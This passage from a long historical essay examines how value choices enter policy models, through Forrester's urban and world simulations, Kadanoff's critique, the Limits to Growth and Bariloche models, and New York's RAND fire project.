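# What past computational governance projects reveal about value choices in problem formulation

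## What is a value choice in a policy model?

Computational governance is the use of computers and formal models to plan, steer or decide public matters. Governments have practised it since the 1950s. The best-known projects include Soviet efforts to optimise the national economy, Chile's Project Cybersyn in the early 1970s, the American engineer Jay Forrester's simulations of cities and the world, and the population projections behind China's one-child policy. Officials and engineers often presented the results as technical findings that could be corrected but should not be put to a vote.

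Before any machine could calculate, someone had to decide what to aim for, what to count, whom to include and what to hold fixed. Some of those decisions were value choices. A value choice is a decision about what or who matters, and how much, that facts alone cannot settle. For example, whether a shorter bus ride for thirty children justifies a much longer one for two is a value choice, although facts about roads and timetables bear on it. A policy model may record that choice as a number in a table alongside facts such as the number of children in the district, with nothing in the notation to distinguish them.

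### The parts of a formulation

Problem formulation means turning a public concern into something computable by choosing a goal, variables, limits and data. (Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, use the same term for the work of data scientists who turn a business aim into a quantity that software can predict.) A formulation has five parts. Take a city that is looking for sites for earthquake shelters:

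- The objective function is the formula that scores each possible outcome, so that a computer can pick the highest or lowest score. The city might take the average distance from home to the nearest shelter and look for the lowest.
- The variables are the quantities that can change in the model, here the sites that get a shelter. A variable that the model lets the planner set is a control variable.
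- A constraint is a limit that the solution may not break, such as the budget.
- The system boundary is the line between what the model includes and what it leaves out. Commuters, tourists and people without a registered address may fall on either side of it.
- The data are the records that supply the numbers. A census places people where they sleep, which suits an earthquake at night better than one at noon.

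A goal as seemingly uncontroversial as minimizing average travel distance may leave people in thinly populated areas with much further to travel, as Petropoulos, Laporte and colleagues (2023) point out in *Operational Research*, an encyclopedic review of the field.

Much of the early work used linear programming, which assumes that the score and the limits all change in proportion to the decisions. Petropoulos and colleagues give the standard form as minimise cx, subject to Ax = b and x ≥ 0. Here x lists the decisions, c lists the score attached to one unit of each, and A and b together express the limits. The American mathematician George Dantzig devised the simplex method for such problems in 1947. It searches for the best x under whatever c the user supplies, but doesn't test whether c is sensible. The model's boundary is harder to spot than c because no term in the formula represents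 it, and the people outside it are absent from both c and A.

The social scientist Werner Ulrich writes in *A Brief Introduction to CSH* that boundary judgements determine which observations and values count as relevant. Critical systems heuristics (CSH) is his method for making these judgements explicit. Its twelve questions, set out in *Assessing assumptions about boundaries with critical systems heuristics* (2022), include who benefits, what measures success, who could change that measure, and who speaks for people, including future generations, who are affected by the decision but have no part in it. Each question has two forms, one about how things are and one about how they ought to be. Ulrich thinks that no method, including CSH, can supply a correct boundary, and that choosing one is a matter of legitimacy for democratic institutions to decide.

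### Cybernetics, operations research and technocracy

Cybernetics is the study of control through feedback in machines, organisms and organisations. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field in a 1948 book. A thermostat, the standard example, measures the temperature, compares it with a target and switches the heating on or off. Cyberneticians saw the same loop in nervous systems, factories and ministries, which was a large part of the subject's appeal to planners. A thermostat holds a room at whatever temperature someone has set, so the value choice lies in the target and in what the sensor measures.

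Operations research uses mathematical models to improve decisions about how an organisation runs. It began in Britain during the Second World War, in support of early radar, and spread to other military operations and then to mining, manufacturing and transport. In the United States, much of it took place at RAND, a research organisation that worked mainly for the Air Force. Operations researchers recognised early that choosing goals was a problem. In *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems* (1953), the RAND economist Charles Hitch complained that analysts usually settled on "the first plausible payoff function which springs to mind", and that calculating with the wrong criterion means answering the wrong question. In *An Appreciation of Systems Analysis* (1955), he described how military analysts were moving from wartime operations to broader and longer-range matters, such as the make-up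 of forces, and said they would need, among other things, a broader concept of criteria. By 1960, in *On the Choice of Objectives in Systems Studies*, he was urging analysts to help clarify the objectives themselves.

Technocracy is government in which technical experts settle questions otherwise left to politics. The word is American and dates from around 1919, and a 1930s movement of that name wanted engineers to run the economy. Using a model does not make a government technocratic, since a minister can read the output and overrule it. There are also good reasons to leave some matters to experts. Voting is a poor way to determine whether a bridge will hold, and officials can favor their friends less easily when they must follow a published formula than when they use their own discretion. Problems arise when the formula also decides who gets a bridge, which is a political question.

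Governments with little else in common adopted these methods after 1945. The war had given the methods prestige, and computers made larger calculations possible. It also helped that the mathematics was not tied to any political system, since a planner can fill c with the targets of a five-year plan as easily as with profits. Petropoulos and colleagues list the people who worked towards linear programming independently, including Leonid Kantorovich, who was planning production in the Soviet Union, Tjalling Koopmans, who was planning transport in the United States, and Dantzig, who was working on military deployment and logistics. Soviet ideologists denounced cybernetics as bourgeois pseudoscience in the early 1950s, but within about ten years the Communist Party had endorsed it.

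According to the historian Joy Rohde's project description at the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, American federal, state and city agencies in the 1960s and 1970s reasoned that social problems had grown so complex that only information technology could make society manageable. Rohde calls the approach malleable because it served both the social programmes of President Johnson's Great Society and American power abroad. The prospect of recasting disputes over urban blight or international conflict as technical challenges appealed to elected and unelected officials.

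### Two programmes, three groups

An invented example shows how much each part of a formulation can affect the result. A government must choose between two programmes, and analysts have estimated, in the same units, how much each programme would benefit each of three equally large groups.

| | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| Rich group | 9 | 2 |
| Middle group | 3 | 3 |
| Poor group | 0 | 4 |
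| Total gain | 12 | 9 |
| Smallest gain | 0 | 2 |

If the objective function is the total gain, A wins by 12 to 9. If it is the smallest gain that any group receives, B wins by 2 to 0. *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness* (Rigobon, 2023) connects the first rule with utilitarianism and the second with the philosopher John Rawls. Both calculations are correct, and better estimates of the same gains would not settle which rule to use.

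A compromise between the two aims still requires a value choice. Suppose the score is w times the total gain plus (1 − w) times the smallest gain. The trade-off weight w sets how much of one aim the planner will give up for the other. Programme A then scores 12w and programme B scores 7w + 2, so A scores higher only when w is above 0.4. Petropoulos and colleagues observe that analysts who use such mixed scores still have the problem of justifying the weights. A survey could establish which w most voters prefer, but deciding whether to follow the majority when the poor group is a minority would be another value choice.

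The poor group might instead fall outside the system boundary, for example because its members are migrant workers and the model covers only citizens. A then wins on the total by 12 to 5 and on the smallest gain by 3 to 2, so it wins for every w between 0 and 1. An analyst who checked both rules would find that they agree, and might report in good faith that the recommendation was robust.

The other parts can change the result too. A constraint that every group must gain at least 1 rules out A, so B wins even if the goal is to maximise the total. If the statistical office records only cash, and the poor group's gain from B comes as free clinic visits, B's recorded gains are 2, 3 and 0. A then wins on the total and ties on the smallest gain. The choice of variables can bring in better options. Suppose the government can split its money and gains are proportional to spending. Spending a quarter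 on A and three quarters on B then gives the groups 3.75, 3 and 3, which beats B on both the total (9.75) and the smallest gain (3). Comparing only A with B would miss this option. Finding such options is a good part of why defenders of formal modelling value it.

### Disputed problems and uncertain facts

In the example, the programmes and groups were already defined. Horst Rittel, a design theorist, and Melvin Webber, a city planner, argued in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973) that public planning seldom starts with such clear definitions. They distinguished "tame" problems, such as an equation or a chess puzzle, where everyone can tell what the task is and when it is done, from "wicked" ones, such as poverty. If poverty means low income, a planner has to ask what causes low income. The cause may be a weak regional economy, a lack of skills or bad health, and each explanation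 suggests a different remedy. Any description of the problem therefore already leans towards a solution, so planners cannot finish describing it before they start solving it. Wicked problems also have no natural stopping point, their solutions are better or worse rather than true or false, and every serious attempt has effects that planners cannot undo.

Rittel and Webber were criticizing the systems analysis of their day, which divided work into orderly phases of understanding a problem, gathering information and solving it, though they quoted Hitch, one of its leading figures, on the need to examine objectives. Their argument is a strong objection to the idea that a social problem has one correct formulation. It is a weaker objection to modelling, because an analyst can build one model of poverty as low income and another of poverty as bad health, then compare their results. Problems also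 differ in how wicked they are. For example, people who disagree bitterly about crime can often agree on what makes a good ambulance route.

Value choices may enter a policy model through its facts as well as its goal. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Richard Rudner (1953) started from the premise that accepting or rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. A scientist would want far more certainty before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. The customary 5 per cent significance level rests on the same kind of judgement, and Rudner interprets it as a willingness to be wrong one time in twenty.

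Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejected the premise that scientists accept or reject hypotheses. He argued that they should assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave acceptance to whoever has to act. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain active virus. Suppose, to use an invented number, that tests make the batch 99 per cent likely to be safe. On the usual rule of maximising expected value, injecting it makes sense if the harm from an unsafe dose is less than 99 times the benefit of a safe one. A vet treating a pet monkey may conclude that it is, and a doctor treating a child that it is not. A scientist who reports the probability lets each of them decide, whereas one who simply declared the batch safe or unsafe would serve one of them badly.

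Rudner anticipated this reply. He wrote that reporting a probability of 99 per cent already means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 99 per cent. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept that hypothesis either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view and conceded that these difficulties might be fatal to it. Later critics examined the judgments scientists make before they calculate a probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* recounts Heather Douglas's study of experiments on dioxin and cancer in rats, in which experts disagreed over whether tissue samples were benign or cancerous. Anyone classifying a doubtful sample must risk either missing a danger or raising a false alarm, and that choice affects the final probability. The dispute is still open. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor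 makes value judgments*, revives Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, while Hatchwell, in *Individual values and inductive risk*, defends Jeffrey.

The outcome of this debate matters less for policy models than one might expect. Philosophers on both sides mostly grant that interests and values influence which problem a scientist takes up, and they disagree about what comes afterwards. A policy model's objective function and boundary are part of choosing the problem. Jeffrey's division of labour still suggests a sensible practice, in which the analyst reports how each option does on each goal and elected people weigh the goals. Rigobon similarly computes the trade-off between the utilitarian and the Rawlsian measure and leaves the choice of a point on it to the designer's preferences. In the two-programme case, the minister would receive two pairs of numbers, 12 and 0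 for A and 9 and 2 for B, and would see that there was something to decide. With the poor group outside the boundary, the pairs would be 12 and 3 for A and 5 and 2 for B, so A would score higher on both and the minister would see no dilemma.

### Contained, hidden, wrong

Three claims about a policy model need different kinds of evidence: that its formulation contains value choices, that the choices are hidden, and that they are wrong. Critics tend to conflate these claims, but a formulation can contain value choices that are neither hidden nor wrong.

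A formulation contains a value choice if a rival formulation fits all the same facts but leads to a different recommendation. Almost any policy model contains a value choice by this test, so pointing one out is a weak criticism. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (Rehak, 2025) finds value-laden decisions in all AI applications. If that is right, their presence cannot separate good applications from bad ones. Rehak instead criticizes the story of "apolitical optimization" for hiding these decisions.

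Whether a choice is hidden depends on who knew about it and who could have found out, so the evidence is in memos, published equations and what officials told the public. A ministry that prints w = 0.7 on the first page of its report has not hidden the choice, but one that announces the "optimal" programme and leaves w in the code has hidden it, even if nobody meant to deceive. The analysts Hitch criticised, who used their first plausible payoff function, had probably not noticed that they were making a choice.

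Showing that a value choice is wrong takes a moral or political argument, which full disclosure does not provide. Petropoulos and colleagues mention traffic lights timed to let the most vehicles through, which may keep drivers on a side street waiting forever. That goal would still be bad if the city published it. A hospital might put its sickest patients first without telling anyone, and many people would approve of the priority and object only to the secrecy.

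## Can the choice of goal decide what a model recommends?

In *Urban Dynamics* (1969), Jay Forrester simulated a city in which four popular ways of helping the poor, including job training and low-cost housing, did little good or made matters worse. Demolishing slums worked better. The physicist Leo Kadanoff argued in 1971 that these "counterintuitive" results followed from Forrester's goals. Kadanoff scored the same model by how attractive the city was to each group of people and reached quite different conclusions. If he was right, the model's recommendations depended on the choice of goal as well as on its equations.

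### A city built from levels and rates

System dynamics is Forrester's method of simulating stocks, flows and feedback loops over time. Forrester (1970), in *Social Systems Analysis*, a report for the Science Council of Canada, held that any changing system consists of levels and rates. A level is an accumulated amount, such as the number of homes in a city. A rate is a flow that raises or lowers a level, such as construction or demolition. The computer moves forward in small steps:

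level at the next step = level now + (inflow − outflow) × length of the step

The new levels then determine the next rates, forming a feedback loop. Some loops reinforce themselves, as when investors see new buildings, conclude that a city is growing, and put up more. Others limit growth, as when the city runs out of land.

Forrester's city has nine levels. Frazier (1971), in *An Answer From the Computer*, an article in Harvard's student newspaper, gave the average number of years that businesses and buildings spend in each class:

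| | First class | Second class | Third class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | New enterprise (12 years) | Mature business (20) | Declining industry (30) |
| Housing | Premium (30) | Worker (50) | Underemployed (50) |
| People | Managers and professionals | Skilled and semi-skilled labour | Underemployed |

The underemployed are people without work or with too little of it, mostly unskilled migrants to the city. Businesses and homes move from left to right as they age. With a lifetime of 12 years, about a twelfth of new enterprises become mature businesses each year, though the pace varies with the economy. People can move up as well as down, and how many of the underemployed move up into labour depends largely on how many jobs there are.

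In Forrester's model, migration depends on an area's "attractiveness", his word for everything that encourages a person to move there. The equations define it as a product of multipliers, which for the underemployed cover jobs, housing, upward mobility, public spending and any housing programme. A strength can therefore cancel a weakness. If good jobs double the flow of arrivals and a housing shortage halves it, the flow doesn't change.

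In Forrester's simulation, a city grows for about a hundred years, until it has filled its land. Construction then drops sharply and the buildings age. Old business premises hold fewer jobs, while old homes pass to poorer people who live in them more densely. Cheap housing keeps drawing in the underemployed after the jobs have gone, and they stop coming only when life in the city is bad enough to deter them. Forrester concluded that depressed areas have too much low-income housing for their jobs, and he called this a social trap.

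Forrester based the model's structure largely on several weeks of conversation with people who knew cities well, and worked closely with John Collins, a former mayor of Boston. Statistics played a small part, since he thought the pattern of connections mattered more than exact numbers. He also thought his model should be judged against the vague "mental models" politicians would otherwise rely on. That standard is fair, because a council that builds low-cost housing also has a theory about who will move in, and nobody can inspect that theory line by line.

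### Five programmes

Forrester ran each programme for fifty years in a city that had already stagnated. Frazier summarised the assumptions and results:

| Programme | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Job creation | Public works jobs, or transport to jobs outside the city | More upward mobility, then many more arrivals and higher taxes |
| Training | 5% of the underemployed become skilled each year, at no cost to the city | Small gains in mobility and new enterprise, mostly offset by arrivals |
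| Outside aid | Money for schools, health and welfare, with no cut in local taxes | 8% more underemployed people, and 9% more of them per available job |
| Low-cost housing | Outside money to house 5% of the underemployed each year | Homes for only 2.5% a year, less new enterprise, more arrivals |
| Slum demolition | Removal of 5% of underemployed housing each year, with the land going to industry | More jobs and upward mobility, and a housing shortage |

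The cheapest homes last fifty years on average, so about 2 per cent of them would disappear each year anyway. Removing 5 per cent a year is well over twice that rate. The resulting shortage is deliberate, because it discourages newcomers who would otherwise compete for the new jobs.

In *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems*, an article that grew out of his testimony to a congressional subcommittee, Forrester (1971) wrote that the first four programmes ranged from neutral to highly detrimental "regardless of the criteria used for judgment". He named two criteria, the economic health of the city and the long-range effect on its low-income population. Some experienced people found his case convincing. Eugene Callender, a past president of the New York Urban Coalition, told an interviewer that he had been extremely hostile at first. Frazier quotes him as saying later, "Grant him a few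 assumptions, and the game makes plenty of sense."

### Kadanoff changes the score

The word "regardless" suggests more than two criteria. Readers have also struggled to establish what Forrester was aiming for. The economist Gregory Ingram, whom Frazier calls a leading critic, complained that Forrester never explicitly defined how he evaluated programmes. Jarzynka (2006), in *Low Income Housing in the Context of Jay Forrester's Urban Dynamics*, took his measure to be economic stagnation. She suggested that quality of life, minimum living standards, or a tally of who gains and who loses would have served as well. Ulak (2023), in *Diagrammatic Abstractions*, an architectural history of the model, likewise finds that Forrester considered a city desirable if it was economically successful.

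In *From Simulation Model to Public Policy*, Kadanoff argued that the surprise in Forrester's results came from the goals, and he proposed attractiveness as a different goal. The model already calculates attractiveness to work out who moves, so using it as a score requires no new theory of cities. It also lets each group judge the city for itself, since people who move there presumably expect to be better off, whatever their arrival does to the tax rate.

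Whether a model shows a programme succeeding can depend on the score used, as an invented example shows. Suppose a simulated city has 1,000 poor adults and 600 jobs for them, and the government adds 100 jobs. If nobody moves, jobs per person rise from 0.6 to 0.7. But suppose about 167 people arrive, bringing the ratio back to 0.6. The programme then achieved nothing as measured by jobs per person. It did harm as measured by the number of people without work, which rose from 400 to 467, and succeeded as measured by the number with work, which rose from 600 to 700.

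Forrester would treat the 167 arrivals as the reason the programme failed. Yet they came because the city offered them something better than they had, which counts in the programme's favour by Kadanoff's standard. Forrester's view is still reasonable, because the original 1,000 residents are no more likely to have a job than before, and a mayor answers to them. Whether a city should give equal weight to people who have not yet moved there is a value choice that running the model cannot settle.

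Forrester's own theory makes his preference for demolition harder to defend as a purely technical finding. He maintained that an area cannot stay more attractive than its surroundings, because migration evens out the difference. A city can only choose which disadvantage limits its population, which he called the "negative counterbalance". The stagnant city has cheap housing but few jobs, while the revived city has plenty of jobs but a housing shortage, which Forrester acknowledged the underemployed would feel most. If the two cities are about equally attractive to a poor family, choosing the revived one means valuing a chance of promotion above an affordable home.

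He replied that people in the revived city move up out of the underemployed class more quickly, which makes room for others, so the city takes in more low-income migrants than the stagnant one did. He called this city a "socio-economic converter". If he was right, demolition helps poor outsiders as well as residents, and the case for it is much stronger than the charge of insensitivity implies. But his argument depends on the new jobs appearing, and critics with other data doubted that they would.

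Forrester had also recommended the procedure that Kadanoff used. In his Canadian report, he wrote that some values are built into a model, while others are kept back for judging the policies it simulates. He added that a single criterion is seldom enough, and that different cities should have different goals. The equations were in print, so anyone with access to a computer could rescore the results. The value choice was therefore easier to see in the book than in Forrester's statement to Congress that the choice of criteria made no difference. Ulak attributes some of the concealment to the diagrams, because their uniform boxes and valves made a political view of cities look objective.

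### Where the city ends

Kadanoff also tested the system boundary. The original model treats a single city in a national environment that never changes. People move between the city and the outside, but the results exclude whatever happens to them outside the city. In the invented example, 167 people moved to the city from other places, where those who stayed may have found it easier to get work. A model of one city includes the crowding the newcomers cause but not any benefit to the places they left.

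Kadanoff and Weinblatt (1972), in *Public Policy Conclusions from Urban Growth Models*, used three models to test three remedies for urban poverty: training for the unskilled, extra jobs for skilled workers, and clearance of "excess" housing to free land for industry. In Forrester's original model, only clearance reduced poverty. In their second model, which covered all the country's central cities and the migration between them, clearance and training both worked, but extra jobs did not. In their third model, which simulated the national economy, including the suburbs, extra jobs could reduce poverty.

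Training probably changed from a failure to a success because the model's boundary changed. If only one city trains its poor, it attracts more poor people from elsewhere, which can't happen if every city does the same. The third model also revised much of the original's structure, so its result on jobs cannot be attributed to the suburbs alone. Even so, a federal department would need the national result because it pays for programmes in many cities at once, while the city result is suitable for a mayor acting alone.

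Forrester recognised this difficulty in his 1971 article, where he wrote that programmes for cities can succeed only if they eventually raise the average quality of life in the whole country. A model that treats a city's surroundings as fixed cannot show whether a programme does this.

### Facts in dispute

Some critics disagreed with Forrester about how cities work, and changing the model's goal would not resolve that disagreement. John Kain, then a professor of government at Harvard, thought Forrester exaggerated how strongly available housing attracts migrants. If Kain was right, low-cost housing would do less damage than Forrester claimed, whatever standard was used to judge it. Jhangiani (1976), in *Reality and value assumptions in social policy formulations*, experimented with the model's assumptions about both facts and values.

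Rider (1972), in *An Examination of Four Housing Policies for New York City*, tested some of Forrester's factual assumptions. Working at RAND, he started from Forrester's model and built an economic model of New York's housing market, using the city's figures for housing stock, rents, operating costs and returns on capital. He agreed with Forrester that demolishing slums while restricting new construction would drive poor people out of the city, but he found little effect on the number of jobs or on upward mobility. On these figures, demolition makes life harder for the poor and gives them almost nothing in return, so it looks bad even by Forrester's goals.

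Other tests showed that an assumption can be implausible, and even look prejudiced, without determining the model's conclusion. Jarzynka, who supports housing assistance, noticed that Forrester counted uninhabitable buildings as available low-income housing, which made cheap homes look plentiful and building more of them look pointless. When she moved the uninhabitable homes into a separate level, a housing shortage appeared and fewer underemployed people came, but little else changed. She conceded that the result gave no grounds for rejecting the model. She also objected to a multiplier that could triple arrivals merely because a city had a low-cost housing programme, but removing it made hardly any difference.

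Her third challenge was Detroit. In the model, a lack of land holds back new business, but Detroit had about 60,000 empty lots and cleared large sites near transport routes, and the businesses still did not come. She proposed racism as one of the missing factors. In *Assumptions In Forrester's Urban Dynamics Model And Their Implications*, Babcock (1972) reported that a "normalized" version of the model revealed a bias present before any data went in, and that the city's equilibrium changed when he fitted the model to urban data. Jaeckel (1972), in *Forrester's Urban Dynamics*, a sociologist's critique, varied the model's assumptions one after another to find which controlled its predictions.

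### How system dynamicists replied

The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) gave Forrester's group $210,000 to validate the model over two years, with a committee of urban experts to judge the outcome. Alfeld, who directed the work at MIT, recalls in his retrospective *Urban dynamics* that the committee rejected nearly all of the model's relationships because they had no published data or literature behind them. When the modellers asked for alternative hypotheses to test, HUD answered that failing to correct a weak hypothesis was not evidence for it. Forrester wrote back that the critics were applying standards from other kinds of modelling. HUD was right about the burden of proof, especially for a model that recommended demolishing people's homes. But the committee members could not run the model themselves, so they could not tell which doubtful numbers mattered.

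Forrester's group studied Kadanoff's objections; the System Dynamics Society's list of the group's memos includes a 20-page one from 1971 on his paper. Later system dynamicists have mostly defended the model's account of how a city behaves. In *How Small System Dynamics Models Can Help the Public Policy Process*, Ghaffarzadegan, Lyneis and Richardson used a version with only three levels: housing, business structures and population. They first added jobs from outside with the links from employment to migration and to business construction switched off. Unemployment fell and stayed down. With the links switched on, newcomers outnumbered the new jobs, businesses built a little less, and unemployment climbed back. On this view, politicians who favour jobs programmes are behaving sensibly, but their model of the city leaves out a feedback loop.

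This defends Forrester's warning about migration well, and the warning holds whatever score one prefers. The small model also makes the source of urban decay easier to see. Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues found that decay depends on two assumptions, that housing lasts longer than business premises and that it is easier to build in a crowded city. Without them the simulated city does not decay, though unemployment still rises. They say the histories of Philadelphia, Chicago and New York follow the model's pattern of growth, stagnation and decline. New York fits poorly, because its population reached a record high in 2000.

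Alfeld's reply is more relevant to the choice of goal, because he applied the same theory to towns with different goals. Lowell, a former mill town in Massachusetts with persistent unemployment of 12 per cent, wanted jobs. Its leaders kept scarce industrial land for industry and refused to rezone an empty factory as a school. Six months later, Wang Industries bought the building and brought in 1,000 jobs. Alfeld is sure the model helped, but he admits nobody could separate its influence from everything else that affected the town.

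Concord, a well-off suburb of Boston where both Forrester and Alfeld lived, wanted to stop growing. The residents used the theory of attractiveness to decide which disadvantages they could tolerate, and chose to limit housing. The town bought land that developers might have built on and held back its utility network. Between 1970 and 1990, its population rose only from 15,000 to 16,500, while the value of a house that initially cost $42,500 rose to more than $300,000. Most young families could no longer afford to move there. According to Alfeld, the residents found the price increase tolerable, "particularly when only the newcomers paid it".

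At Palm Coast in Florida, a property developer used a version of the model to argue that ageing houses would eventually provide affordable homes, so it did not need to build them all at the start. These cases support the system dynamicists' claim that their method can serve many goals. They also support Kadanoff, because the theory helped one town attract employers and another keep out newcomers but did not determine either aim, and the people who lost out in Concord were not represented at the meetings.

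### The world as a single system

The Club of Rome, a private group of about a hundred people from many countries, asked Forrester to apply his method to the world. His model, published in *World Dynamics* in 1971, uses equations to link five levels: population, capital investment, natural resources, pollution, and the share of capital in agriculture. Forrester assumed, for instance, that the death rate would double if pollution reached 20 times its 1970 level and increase tenfold if it reached 60 times that level.

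If nothing changes in Forrester's model, resources run down and industry declines, and by 2020 the quality of life has fallen far enough to stop population growth. In another run, Forrester cut the use of resources by 75 per cent from 1970. Industry then grows until it causes a pollution crisis, and the population peaks in 2030, then falls to a sixth of its former size within twenty years. Increasing investment by 20 per cent also causes a pollution crisis. If the normal birth rate is also halved, the quality of life improves for about thirty years, but the population still collapses.

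In Forrester's model, one combination of changes stabilises the population and raises the quality of life by about half. From 1970, it reduces normal investment by 40 per cent, the birth rate and pollution by 50 per cent each, resource use by 75 per cent and food production by 20 per cent. Forrester acknowledged that this would end economic growth, and asked whether people would accept that.

The choice of score strongly influenced how these runs look. Forrester's quality-of-life score combines material living standards, food, crowding and pollution, and it peaks in the 1950s. Actual average life expectancy rose by roughly ten years between 1950 and 1970, so a score based on how long people lived would have shown one of the greatest improvements in history over the same decades.

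*The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and two colleagues, developed this work into a more detailed model called World3, which tracked population, industrial output, food, resources and pollution. In the standard run, growth continues until resources become too costly to extract, and industry and population decline before 2100. The team also found runs in which early limits on population and capital led to a stable world. The book influenced the missile engineer Song Jian, who drew on Club of Rome work to project China's population.

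World3 treated the world as a single unit, with one average for food per person. Averages were good enough for asking whether total growth could continue, but they could not show whether one region was starving while another had a surplus, or who should stop growing first. A policy of zero growth for the world would affect Sweden and Bangladesh differently, and the model had no variable to represent that difference.

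Economists and others criticized the model's factual basis. Researchers at the University of Sussex showed in 1973 that small yearly improvements in finding resources, recycling and controlling pollution could postpone the collapse indefinitely. William Nordhaus complained in the same year that Forrester had tested the relationships in his model against hardly any data. Allen (1975), in *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, concluded that Forrester and Meadows overstated how suitable their model was for making policy. Forrester replied to optimists about technology that solving one shortage lets growth continue until it meets another limit. That is plausible if technology improves in one area at a time, but the Sussex team had assumed improvement in several at once.

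Later data partly support the 1972 scenarios. Graham Turner, at Australia's national science agency, reported in 2008 that thirty years of figures were close to the standard run. Gaya Herrington found in 2021 that recent data fitted two other scenarios best. One assumed twice the original resources and ended in a collapse caused by pollution. The other assumed very rapid technological progress and led to a much milder decline. The two had barely diverged by the time of her study, so the fit so far is little help in predicting which will follow. Forrester's simpler model has done worse on timing, since the world's population was still growing when it passed eight billion in 2022.

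### A model that began with basic needs

Latin American scientists saw an early version of the MIT work at a meeting in Rio de Janeiro in 1970 and objected that it started from a future crisis, when much of humanity already faced hunger, illiteracy and early death. A team at the Bariloche Foundation in Argentina, led by the geologist Amílcar Herrera, built an alternative model and published it in 1976 as *Catastrophe or New Society?*. The model is usually called the Latin American World Model or the Bariloche model.

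The team stated its norms at the outset. It wanted an egalitarian society in which production served basic needs rather than profit and everyone took part in decisions. It then asked whether such a world was materially possible. The model divided the world into four regions: the developed countries, Latin America, Africa and Asia. Each had five sectors, for food, housing, education, capital goods, and other goods and services. Output in a sector followed a formula that economists commonly use:

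output = A × capital^α × labour^(1 − α)

Here A is the state of technology, and α is how strongly output depends on capital. World3 simulated what would happen under given policies. The Bariloche computer instead searched for the division of capital and labour that maximised life expectancy at birth, its objective function, within limits such as how quickly an economy could shift its resources. Food, housing and education were the means of raising life expectancy.

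The results were hopeful for most regions. Latin America and Africa could meet everyone's basic needs within about a generation of adopting the policies in 1980. Asia ran short of food as its farmland filled up, and would need higher yields or slower population growth. Equality was part of the goal, and in the model it also made the goal much easier to reach. The team found that a country that kept its existing distribution of income would need several times more output per head to meet the same needs.

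The model can be criticised even though the team was open about its norms. The team did not treat pollution and mineral exhaustion as serious limits, because it judged that technology could deal with them. This was an uncertain factual assumption, and it favoured the conclusion the team hoped for. The model also assumed that governments would adopt an egalitarian programme, without simulating how they might come to do so or who would resist. Life expectancy is also an incomplete goal. The average can rise while a minority is left behind, and people may live long lives without freedom or participation, which were among the team's stated aims.

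### Telling the disagreements apart

The dispute over goals is separate from the dispute over physical limits. Suppose the Bariloche team kept its goal but accepted World3's figures for resources and pollution. A plan to raise life expectancy through more industry could then end in the collapse that Meadows's team predicted, and the region would miss its own target. Even if the teams agreed on values, they would still disagree about limits. That disagreement concerns ore deposits, crop yields and the pace of invention, and later evidence can at least narrow it.

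If Meadows's team accepted the optimistic assumptions about technology, the threat of collapse would recede, but their model's single world average would still give no reason to feed the poorest first, whereas the Bariloche model would. This disagreement is about who matters and how urgently, so surveys of mineral reserves are irrelevant to it.

In some runs, the model's recommendation is hard to separate from the choice of goal. Forrester simulated halving industrial pollution in a world heading for a crisis. The crisis came twenty years later than it otherwise would have, when the population was 25 per cent larger. He described this as a failure because more people would suffer the consequences. Another reader of the same curves might consider the pollution controls well worth having because they gave billions of people twenty more years of ordinary life.

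## What happens when a measurable quantity stands in for the real aim?

Kadanoff and Forrester disagreed about what a city should aim for, but everyone in New York's fire project agreed that the aim was to save lives and property. Nobody knew, however, how many lives or buildings the city would save by putting a fire station on one street rather than another. The analysts therefore used response time, the time a fire company takes to reach an alarm, as a proxy, or measurable substitute, for that aim. From 1972, New York relied partly on models of response time to decide which companies to close. Many of the closings were in poor districts where fires were already common, and critics have blamed the models for the fire damage that followed.

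### More alarms than engines

The New York City-RAND Institute, a partnership between RAND and the city government under Mayor John Lindsay, ran a fire project from January 1968 to September 1975. *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science* (Green and Kolesar, 2004) gives an insider's account, since Peter Kolesar worked on the project. Alarms had nearly doubled, from 116,000 in 1963 to 227,000 in 1968, while the fire department's resources had hardly grown. Some fire companies, each a crew with its own engine or ladder truck, answered more than 8,000 alarms a year, nearly one an hour.

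Adding companies helped less than the department expected. Catherine O'Hagan Wolfe, in *"The Fires..." by Joe Flood*, retells one case from RAND's reports. In 1967 the department put a new company, Engine 85, in the Bronx firehouse of the overworked Engine 82, hoping to halve Engine 82's workload. A year later Engine 82 was still the busiest company in the city and Engine 85 was the second busiest. Dispatchers sent three engines and two ladder trucks to every alarm if they could, and fewer when companies were out. A simulation showed that Engine 85 therefore went mostly to rubbish fires and false alarms, as an unneeded second or third engine. RAND and the department responded with "adaptive response", which sent fewer companies at first to alarms that were probably minor.

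That policy also involved a judgement about which mistakes to risk. New alarm boxes let callers speak to a dispatcher. If nobody spoke, the department sent one engine, and later, at the busiest times, none. In one South Bronx trial, a patrol of police and a fire marshal went to 196 silent alarms and found that 190 were false. Ignoring all 196 would have been right 97 per cent of the time but would have missed six genuine calls. Whether that is acceptable depends on what else the engines could be doing and how bad a missed fire is, much as Rudner argued about drugs and belt buckles.

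### Why the analysts chose response time

Deaths and damage were the obvious measures, but fatal fires are too rare to help decide where to place a single company. By Wolfe's figures, New York had about 127,000 fires in 1970, and people died in 245 of them, less than one a year for each of the city's 375 or so fire companies. If the department moved a company and fatal fires nearby went from one to none, chance could easily explain the change. Deaths also depend on things that fire companies do not control. Of the 310 people who died that year, 93 died in fires related to smoking, and 21 were children who had been left alone.

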